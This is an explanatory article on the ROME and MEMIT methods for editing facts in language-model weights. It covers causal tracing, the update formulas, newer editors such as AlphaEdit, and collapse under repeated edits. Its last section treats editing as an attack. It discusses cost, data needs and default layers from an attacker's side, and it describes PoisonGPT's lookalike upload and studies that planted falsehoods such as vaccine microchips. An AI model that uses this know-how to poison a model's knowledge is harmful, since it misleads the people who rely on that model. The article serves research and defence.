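# ROME and MEMIT: how facts are edited in a language model's weights, and why attackers can use the methods

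## Locating a fact inside a language model

ROME and MEMIT are methods for changing what a language model outputs as fact. Each calculates a small change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and applies it directly without further training. After one such edit, a model's output will place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while its text about nearly everything else remains ordinary. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits one fact at a time, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Later that year, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. The researchers wanted to learn how models store knowledge and to correct it with little computation. In both papers, they also warn that a malicious user could plant false information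 the same way.

ROME and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods, which identify the weights that seem to hold a fact and then change them. The evidence for locating facts is weaker than the evidence for editing them. This matters for judging the threat because an edit could still work even if the method is wrong about where the fact is stored.

### Facts, layers and weights

Researchers who edit language models write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They check for the fact by having the model continue text, because the model contains no list of triples. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and researchers treat the fact as present if the model goes on to name Seattle.

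Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model at the centre of the ROME experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by present standards. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector. Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and it is the only route by which one token can affect another. The MLP layer, the feed-forward part, processes each token's vector separately. Writing $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$:

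$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is attention's contribution and $m$ is the MLP layer's. Because each layer adds to a running total, its contribution remains available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

The MLP contribution comes from two weight matrices with a nonlinear step in between:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,k$$

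The function $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector and $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. The vector $k$ that enters the second matrix is the key, and the vector $m$ that comes out is the value. On this reading, the second matrix works as a lookup table, so a key that stands for the Space Needle produces a value that carries facts about the Space Needle. ROME and MEMIT change only this second matrix.

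An editor therefore needs the matrix itself, so only people who have a model's weights can use these methods. Outsiders can edit open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, but not models they can reach only through a website or a programming interface.

Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer about Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives that answer when the question is worded differently. Specificity, also called locality, is how well the edit preserves answers about other subjects, such as basketball for Kobe Bryant. To measure all three, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. Their main scores are fairly lenient, because an edit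 counts as effective if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

### Causal tracing

The ROME researchers used causal tracing to find where in the model's layers a fact comes from. They corrupted the model's input, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

The experimenters first run the prompt about the Space Needle through the model normally and save the vector at every token and layer. They then run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the initial vectors for the tokens that spell "Space Needle". The noise has three times the normal spread of such vectors. The rest of the sentence is intact, but the model has lost most of what identified the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. Next, they repeat the corrupted run, but replace the vector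 at a single token and layer with the one saved from the clean run, and let the model finish its computation. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that vector carried something the answer depends on. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a vector brings the answer back.

Two quantities summarise it. Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ in the corrupted run with vector $h$ restored. Then:

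$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one state raises it again. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. For a prompt about the Space Needle, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 after the noise is added, so the total effect is 0.922.

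The ROME experiment ran this test on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%, which noise cut to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, close to half of the loss. An appendix instead gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the gain about 6.5 points, or roughly a third of the loss. The strong effect at this token was the new finding. Vectors in the top layers at the very end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's output comes directly from there.

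Meng and colleagues then measured the contributions of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring one MLP output alone did almost nothing, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points at the peak, compared with 1.6 for attention. The MLP peak they report at layer 17 therefore reflects the combined effect of layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model, and not the effect of a single layer.

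A follow-up test gives better evidence that the MLP layers matter. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but froze all MLP outputs at that token in their damaged state. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then stopped helping, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. So the low-layer vectors seem to help largely because the MLP layers above them process them.

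Some individual facts don't follow the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", at the start of the product's name. When it names the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mostly on "Madame".

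The ROME researchers hypothesized from these results that middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name, take in a vector that encodes the subject and output its properties, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, and this conjecture turned out to be important.

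Later studies support the claim about the subject's last token more consistently than the claim about MLP layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found the same site in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor MLP layers. They swapped in a different subject (Pelé for Michael Jordan) where the ROME researchers had added noise, so the pattern does not depend on the noise. They guess that any model that processes text from left to right will show it, because the end of a name is the first point at which the whole name is available. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the strongest effects at the subject's last token in GPT-J, LLaMA-3-8B and two Qwen models. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention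 layers in Qwen-based models contribute more at that token than the MLP layers do.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

MEMIT's developers chose which layers to edit by tracing 501 facts through GPT-J. They looked for the layers where freezing the MLP outputs did the most damage, and settled on layers 3 to 8. ROME's default layer has a similar origin. Finding where the model keeps a fact and changing it there looks like common sense.

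Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit each individual fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one, restoring five MLP layers at a time. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last, and computed a rewrite score for each edit, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the place to edit, then edits at any given layer should work best for the facts that trace strongly to that layer.

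Tracing effects do not predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. At layer 6 of GPT-J (counting from one), which is ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounts for 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raises that to 94.8%.

There is a reason to be careful with that headline figure. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% presumably reflects the gap between the last layer and all the others. The results for rewordings are more telling, since success there was far less uniform. These are the shares of variance in ROME's scores that Hase and colleagues could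 account for:

| Score | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New answer to rewordings | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Similar subjects left unchanged | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 62.9% |

Tracing adds at most 2.4 points, so the negative result holds despite the objection. It also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with a different way of localizing facts, and among only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

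The researchers then looked for conditions under which tracing would predict editing success. They tested erasing and strengthening facts as well as replacing them, and they tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning alongside ROME. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variance in rewrite scores. That result came from a contrived task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer even when noise is added to the subject.

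The ROME and MEMIT papers, however, contain evidence that edits work better where the measured effects are high. Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, where the MLP effects had also peaked. With MEMIT, they compared four sets of layers inside the high-effect region of GPT-J with one set of late layers outside it, and the late layers did considerably worse.

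Both sets of results can be true. The layer tests average over many facts, and on average tracing points to a part of the model where edits work well. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts and found that the trace gave almost no information about where to edit each one. They accept that tracing helped identify the right token. They object to using a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored in the edited place, and they seem plainly right, since the edit would very likely have succeeded somewhere else too.

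The paper suggests that an edit can work in a layer where the fact is not stored because information builds up over many layers, and a strong enough change in one of them can override what the others contribute. In the paper's words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the conjecture in the ROME paper and equally unproven. The two papers cite the same 2021 study of the model BERT for opposite claims, one that changing the order of layers makes little difference and the other that it does great damage.

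Later work has mostly supported the doubt that a fact is stored in a single layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Space Needle fact in GPT-2 XL to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. They traced the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. They used only a handful of hand-picked prompts, but where a fact is stored should not depend on how the question is phrased. Results also vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that generate text by filling in blanks. Across layers, tracing effects correlated almost perfectly with edit success in LLaDA (0.98), but only loosely in Dream (0.33).

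### What an attacker can skip

The dispute over where a model stores facts hardly matters to someone who wants to plant a falsehood. The attacker needs the edit to succeed, and in GPT-J it succeeded at nearly every layer tested. Those success rates would stand even if the localization hypothesis were wrong. Uncertainty about where facts are stored therefore does not imply that editing attacks (the use of knowledge editing to make a model give false, biased or otherwise harmful output) are fragile.

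The attacker also doesn't have to trace the fact. The released code comes with default layers for particular models, and these do well even when a trace points to a different layer. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT-2 XL by editing layer 17, the default in a popular editing toolkit. A trace of that fact pointed to layer 7. The edit worked at layer 17, and editing layer 7 gave much the same result.

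Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much accuracy is lost by editing every fact at the same layer. They used a corrected version of ROME to try every layer for every fact, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, choosing the layer separately for each fact gave 100% accuracy on the edited prompt in all three models they tested. One fixed layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where GPT-2 XL reached 82.6% with the fixed layer and 89.0% with a layer chosen for each fact. The layers that worked well differed between models but depended little on the dataset. Layers chosen by tracing usually did worse than the best fixed layer, though better than layers picked at random.

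A new model therefore requires some work, but only once, and anyone can reuse the result. Researchers still often use tracing to choose the layers. *Moir* (2026) reports tracing six recent models to set MEMIT's layers, and in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The default layers for a raw model might therefore suit its assistant version badly. The shift might also matter little for editing, since the peaks predict so little, and researchers can find out by trying the edit.

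## Writing new facts with ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT both treat the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a store that maps keys to values. ROME writes a fact into one chosen layer using two vectors and one formula. MEMIT uses a closely related formula to write thousands of facts at once and divides the change among several layers.

Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, and the matrix has to handle far more than 6,400 inputs, so many keys overlap. Changing the output for one key therefore also changes the output for every key that resembles it. Most of the mathematics in ROME and MEMIT deals with limiting these unintended changes.

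### ROME in three steps

To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key $k$ for the subject. The vector that enters $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle" varies with the words before it, so Meng and colleagues add the subject's name to the end of 50 short random passages generated by the model and average the 50 resulting keys.

Next comes a value $v$ that will make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent on the vector alone, with all weights frozen. It substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token and adjusts $z$ to minimise

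$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt about the location, and the $x_j$ are random passages placed before $p$. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second term compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ on a prompt $p'$ of the form "Space Needle is a". It grows if the substitution makes the model less likely to predict that the Space Needle is a tower.

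This second term matters because the key represents the subject, not the question. Roughly the same key enters $W$ whatever a user asks about the Space Needle, and the new value comes out. One prompt about what the subject is is unlikely to protect everything else the model could state about it. The specificity score wouldn't show the damage, because it tests only other subjects. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) lists unintended changes to other facts about the same subject among the known faults of current editors.

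The last step inserts the pair. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the old keys and the columns of $V_0$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit between the two, which means that $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. The new matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while giving exactly $v$ for $k$:

$$\min_{W'} \tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K_0 - V_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

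Introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero. The result is

$$W'K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtract the condition that $W$ already met, write $C$ for $K_0K_0^\top$, and the old values drop out:

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ and requiring the answer $v$ fixes the multipliers:

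$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector. The column $\Lambda$ points from the old output towards the new one. The row $C^{-1}k$ determines which inputs the change affects, because the output for any other key moves by $\Lambda$ times that key's dot product with the row.

$C$ summarizes the old keys in enough detail to compute the harm an edit does. If the edit changes the matrix by $\Delta$, the total squared change in the outputs for all old keys is the trace of $\Delta C\Delta^\top$. Multiplying $k$ by $C^{-1}$ turns the row away from directions that many old keys share. Nobody has a list of the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The protection is therefore statistical, and facts that seldom come up in such text get little of it.

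The formula can also be derived without the assumption about training. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives it with the goal that the new matrix reproduce the old matrix's outputs for the old keys, whether or not those outputs were a good fit.

### A store small enough to check by hand

Let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the old keys be (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Then

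$$C = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The edit is to send $k$ = (1,0) to $v$ = (0,1). The row vector $C^{-1}k$ is (2/3, −1/3), its overlap with $k$ is 2/3, and the gap $v - Wk$ is (−1, 1), so $\Lambda$ is (−3/2, 3/2). Adding the product to $W$ gives

$$W' = \begin{bmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The key (1,0) now yields (0,1), as required. The key (0,1) yields (0.5, 0.5) and the key (1,1) yields (0.5, 1.5), each off by a squared distance of 0.5, for a total error of 1. Ignoring $C$ and using $k$ itself as the row would leave the output for (0,1) unchanged but change the output for (1,1) to (0,2), for a total error of 2. Taking the old keys into account therefore halves the total error.

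### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

A hard constraint for each of thousands of facts is a lot to ask of one matrix. MEMIT drops the constraint and counts errors on new facts alongside errors on old ones. With the new keys as the columns of $K$ and the new values as the columns of $V$, it minimises

$$\|W'K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|W'K - V\|^2$$

Writing $W' = W + \Delta$, the least-squares condition for both sets together is

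$$(W + \Delta)(C + KK^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + VK^\top$$

Subtracting $WC = V_0K_0^\top$ once more, and writing $R = V - WK$ for the gaps between the wanted and the current outputs, leaves

$$\Delta = RK^\top\,(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

In the small example, $C + KK^\top$ is [[3,1],[1,2]] and the key (1,0) now yields (0.6, 0.4). The value has moved only 40% of the way to its target. In return, the other two keys suffer much less:

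| Key | Before | ROME | $C$ ignored | MEMIT, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| (0,1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| (1,1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0.8, 1.2) |
| Squared damage to the other two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.16 |

For a single fact, MEMIT's change is ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$, which is 2/3 in the example. Scaling $C$ changes the size of MEMIT's edit but not ROME's, because the scale cancels out of ROME's formula. Meng and colleagues set $C$ to the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled text times a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A lower weight favours the new facts. Dividing $C$ by ten in the example would move the value 87% of the way to its target.

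MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact it first finds, again by gradient descent, a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the subject's hidden state $h^L$ after the last of these layers, $L$. It then works upwards. At layer $l$ the target is to add

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

The algorithm assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8, which gets all the remainder. It runs the model again after each change, because altering a lower layer changes the inputs to the higher ones. Measuring the gap again each time also lets later layers make up part of what earlier ones missed. If every layer closed just 40% of its share, as in the example, and the contributions simply added up, the six layers would close 68% of the gap.

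Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 single CounterFact edits confined to one layer, using a corrected version of ROME. In GPT-J the results were almost identical, with generalization to rewordings of 97.3% for ROME and 97.1% for MEMIT. In Llama-2-7B, ROME generalized better, at 96.7% against 91.7%. They also derived a formula that applies ROME's exact constraint to batches, and it performed much like MEMIT on up to 10,000 facts. So mass editing doesn't depend on MEMIT's compromise. Solving for all the facts together seems to matter more, and spreading the change over layers helped GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with the largest batches.

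### The original scores

These are the CounterFact results from 2022, in per cent. Specificity starts below 100 because even an unedited model sometimes prefers the false answer.

| Edits and model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, single edits, GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| ROME, single edits, GPT-J | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
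| MEMIT, 10,000 together, GPT-J | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 together, GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 81.6 |
| ROME, 10,000 in succession, GPT-J | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |

ROME's single edits far exceeded what the lenient efficacy score requires. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on rewordings. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% efficacy, but its specificity fell to 40.4%.

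The edits also carried over into free text. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister and as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit did not include these details; the model generated them to fit the new fact. It placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy both before and after the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edits. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as that of a constrained form of fine-tuning, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

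Each score is based on which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, so a model reduced to noise would score about 50% on all three. The 50% in the last row of the table is therefore not evidence of partial success.

### One direction, and sometimes one format

An edit that writes (Space Needle, is located in, Paris) changes what follows the words "Space Needle", but it doesn't make the model name the Space Needle when someone asks for a landmark in Paris. The key comes from the subject's last token, and a prompt that mentions only Paris never produces that key. Both 2022 papers acknowledge this limit. To reverse "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple", an editor must make a second edit with "Apple's CEO" as the subject.

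An edit can also fail when the prompt's format changes. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made edits with prompts phrased as questions and then tested the same facts as sentences to complete. About 70% of the successful edits failed the second test. When asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the planted year, 1904, but it completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites later benchmarks in which edits weaken under natural questions and free-form answers, and others that test whether an edit also changes the facts that depend on it. High generalization on CounterFact therefore shows that an edit survives rewording of a sentence, not that the model has adopted a belief.

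### Damage from repeated edits

ROME was designed to edit a single fact. When Meng and colleagues compared it with MEMIT on GPT-J, ROME performed well up to 10 successive edits but degraded from 32 on. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that it broke down later, between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample. The results probably differ because of when each team scored the edits. Meng and colleagues scored all of them after the last one, whereas the later study scored each new edit as it was made, and new edits keep succeeding for a while after old ones have started to fail.

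The decline has two phases. At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and some of its skill at ordinary language tasks. Then, after a single edit, it loses nearly everything, including the capacity to take further edits. With ROME, the researchers traced this collapse to "disabling edits", which ruined the model even when they were the first edit made. Such an edit changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal one. MEMIT, applied one fact at a time to GPT-J, lasted for about 1,400 edits, forgot roughly a third as many facts as ROME, and showed no disabling edits.

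The likely mechanism is that the edited matrix drifts from the original as edits accumulate. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured the size of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL (the sum of its entries' absolute values) over a long series of edits. It grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, compared with at most 0.27% with ordinary fine-tuning. The rest of the network was trained to work with the outputs of the original matrix, not of one several times as large. ROME's $C$ makes the problem worse because it is a fixed summary of the original model's inputs and gives no extra weight to facts added by earlier edits.

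In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) give a geometric account of how edits could harm a model. A model's hidden vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio between the largest and smallest variation exceeds a million. A small disturbance in a direction with little variation is therefore huge relative to the normal signal there. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that these directions carry anything the model needs, as the researchers acknowledge. The case that edits harm reasoning rests on their benchmarks, where supplying new facts through retrieved text beat every weight-editing method.

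### Repairs, and how the methods fare on newer models

Some repairs are small, such as R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, which *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes as a way to reduce ROME's collapses. Xu and colleagues confine each edit to the few dimensions that matter most for it, which preserved over 70% of the model's general abilities.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, goes further. ROME and MEMIT trade harm to old keys against success on new ones, and AlphaEdit tries to rule the harm out. It looks for directions that no old key uses, the null space of $C$, and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then gives $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so every old key yields its old value. Within that space the method fits the new facts, keeps the change small, and protects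 the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The same least-squares algebra gives

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

AlphaEdit could change nothing in the small example, because the three keys use both available dimensions and leave no null space. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli report that $C$ is always invertible in practice, and an invertible matrix has no null space either. Fang and colleagues get around this by treating every direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as unused, so the guarantee, though exact in theory, is only approximate in any real model.

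After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.9%, far above MEMIT's 65.7% and ROME's 64.4%. MEMIT scored 98.6% in the same test on GPT-J, the model behind its best-known results. GPT-J seems to be unusually easy to edit, as Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli also noticed, so the 2022 figures overstate how well MEMIT works in general.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, applied edits one at a time to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored the answers themselves, not which of two was more probable. These are the shares of edits that held at the end of each series:

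| Successive edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 61% | 68% | 93% |
| 100 | 8% | 3% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0% | 84% |

A single edit still works about as well as it did in 2022, but as few as ten in a row do not. On Mistral-7B, even single edits worked only about 80% of the time with either method. By 7,000 edits, AlphaEdit was also failing, with a score of 2% on Llama-3.

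Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, they found efficacy near 50%, no better than chance, in all four models they tested at that scale. GPT-J's efficacy returned to 98% at 10,000 edits, which they couldn't explain. Text from the edited models was often incoherent even at 2,000 edits, possibly because of a fault in the released code. The method transferred well to Qwen2.5-3B (99.8% efficacy) but badly to Gemma-2-2B (45%). Gemma-2-2B rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the running total, which throws off the method's calculations. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 had scored near chance too, so the failure may be due more to the test than to the model.

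Li and colleagues made 839 CounterFact edits to two Llama models and to Qwen3-8B, the newest model in these comparisons, and required exact answers. ROME and MEMIT lost nearly all their efficacy in the Llamas. In Qwen3, ROME kept 98% and MEMIT 86%, but with ROME at most a fifth of the model's answers to unrelated prompts stayed exactly the same.

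## What the methods give an attacker

In most of this research, the attacker downloads an open-weight model, edits its weights and publishes the result for other people to use. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version, in which the attacker passes the edited model off as a good general-purpose one, and people either run it as it is or train it further for their own work. The attacker doesn't need the original training data or access to the victims' computers, but does need people to choose the edited copy over the original.

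Both original papers warned of such misuse, and Meng and colleagues advised against treating any language model as an authoritative source of facts.

In *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 blog post from the company Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, under a name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, GPT-J's developer. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%, and they concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But there is little reason to expect a test about toxic language to detect a changed fact about space flight, so the result is weaker evidence than they suggest.

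They also give no sign that the model fooled anyone, although the edit worked and the upload went through. Hugging Face already stopped outsiders from uploading under EleutherAI's real name, so the trick depended on users overlooking a missing letter. The site disabled the repository after the company admitted what it was. The post also advertises the company's own tool for proving where a model came from, and includes a waiting list for it.

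People give three reasons why editing suits this kind of attack, and each is partly true: it takes little compute, needs almost no data and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Cost

One ROME edit takes about 2 seconds on GPT-2 XL with a single workstation graphics card, and about 4 seconds on GPT-J. That is fast enough for an attacker who wants to plant one false claim.

Editing large numbers of facts is slow. Meng and colleagues timed four methods on 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The fluency score measures the variety of short word sequences in the model's text, so it falls when the model repeats itself.

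| Method | Time | Efficacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 15.2% | 622 |
| MEND | 98 seconds | 15.7% | 618 |
| Fine-tuning | 29 minutes | 99.4% | 294 |
| MEMIT | 7.4 hours | 98.9% | 620 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 12.3 hours | 50.2% | 590 |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statements, was about 15 times as fast as MEMIT and planted the answers just as well. But it also ruined the model's ability to write, which users would notice almost at once. MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, was by far the fastest but achieved almost nothing at this scale, and the second network takes hours or days to train beforehand. MEMIT's advantage for an attacker is therefore that the model still works afterwards, not that the method is fast. MEMIT could also be made much faster, because 6.5 of the 7.4 hours were spent computing target vectors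 one at a time, and a better implementation could compute them in parallel.

The comparison somewhat understates what fine-tuning can do, because Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only one layer and the baseline dates from 2022. For single edits to GPT-J, a constrained form of fine-tuning matched ROME on fluency and very nearly matched it on specificity. It did worse on reworded prompts, where the planted answer was more probable than the true one 48% of the time, against 99% for ROME.

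### Data

ROME needs one statement of the new fact and no labelled examples. ROME and MEMIT also need $C$, the summary of old keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 XL from 100,000 key vectors computed from Wikipedia text. Estimating $C$ takes some work but is only a small obstacle for an attacker, because the text needs no labels and can be unrelated to the planted fact, and one set of statistics serves for every later edit to the same layer.

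*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the small data requirement among the reasons editing is dangerous. By its estimate, ROME and MEMIT need one example per fact, while lightweight fine-tuning needs hundreds and full fine-tuning needs thousands. The fine-tuning figures make sense for teaching a model a task but look too high for changing one fact, since the fine-tuning baselines in the ROME paper trained on the same single statement that ROME received. An attacker who fine-tunes doesn't need more data for each falsehood, but may well get an edit that fails when someone rewords the question.

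### Planting falsehoods

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed treating knowledge editing as a security threat and coined the term "editing attack". The final version appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They collected commonsense falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and specialist ones that used rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". They planted these in five models with ROME, with fine-tuning of a single layer, and with in-context editing, which states the falsehood in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. An edit counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the false one in meaning, a stricter test than CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities.

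Each cell gives efficacy for commonsense falsehoods and then for specialist ones, in per cent:

| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 | 76 / 60 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 | 95 / 88 |
| Alpaca-7B | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 | 94 / 96 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 | 97 / 99 |

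ROME can plant falsehoods, but whether it does so better than fine-tuning depends on the model. It did much better in both versions of Mistral and much worse in Alpaca.

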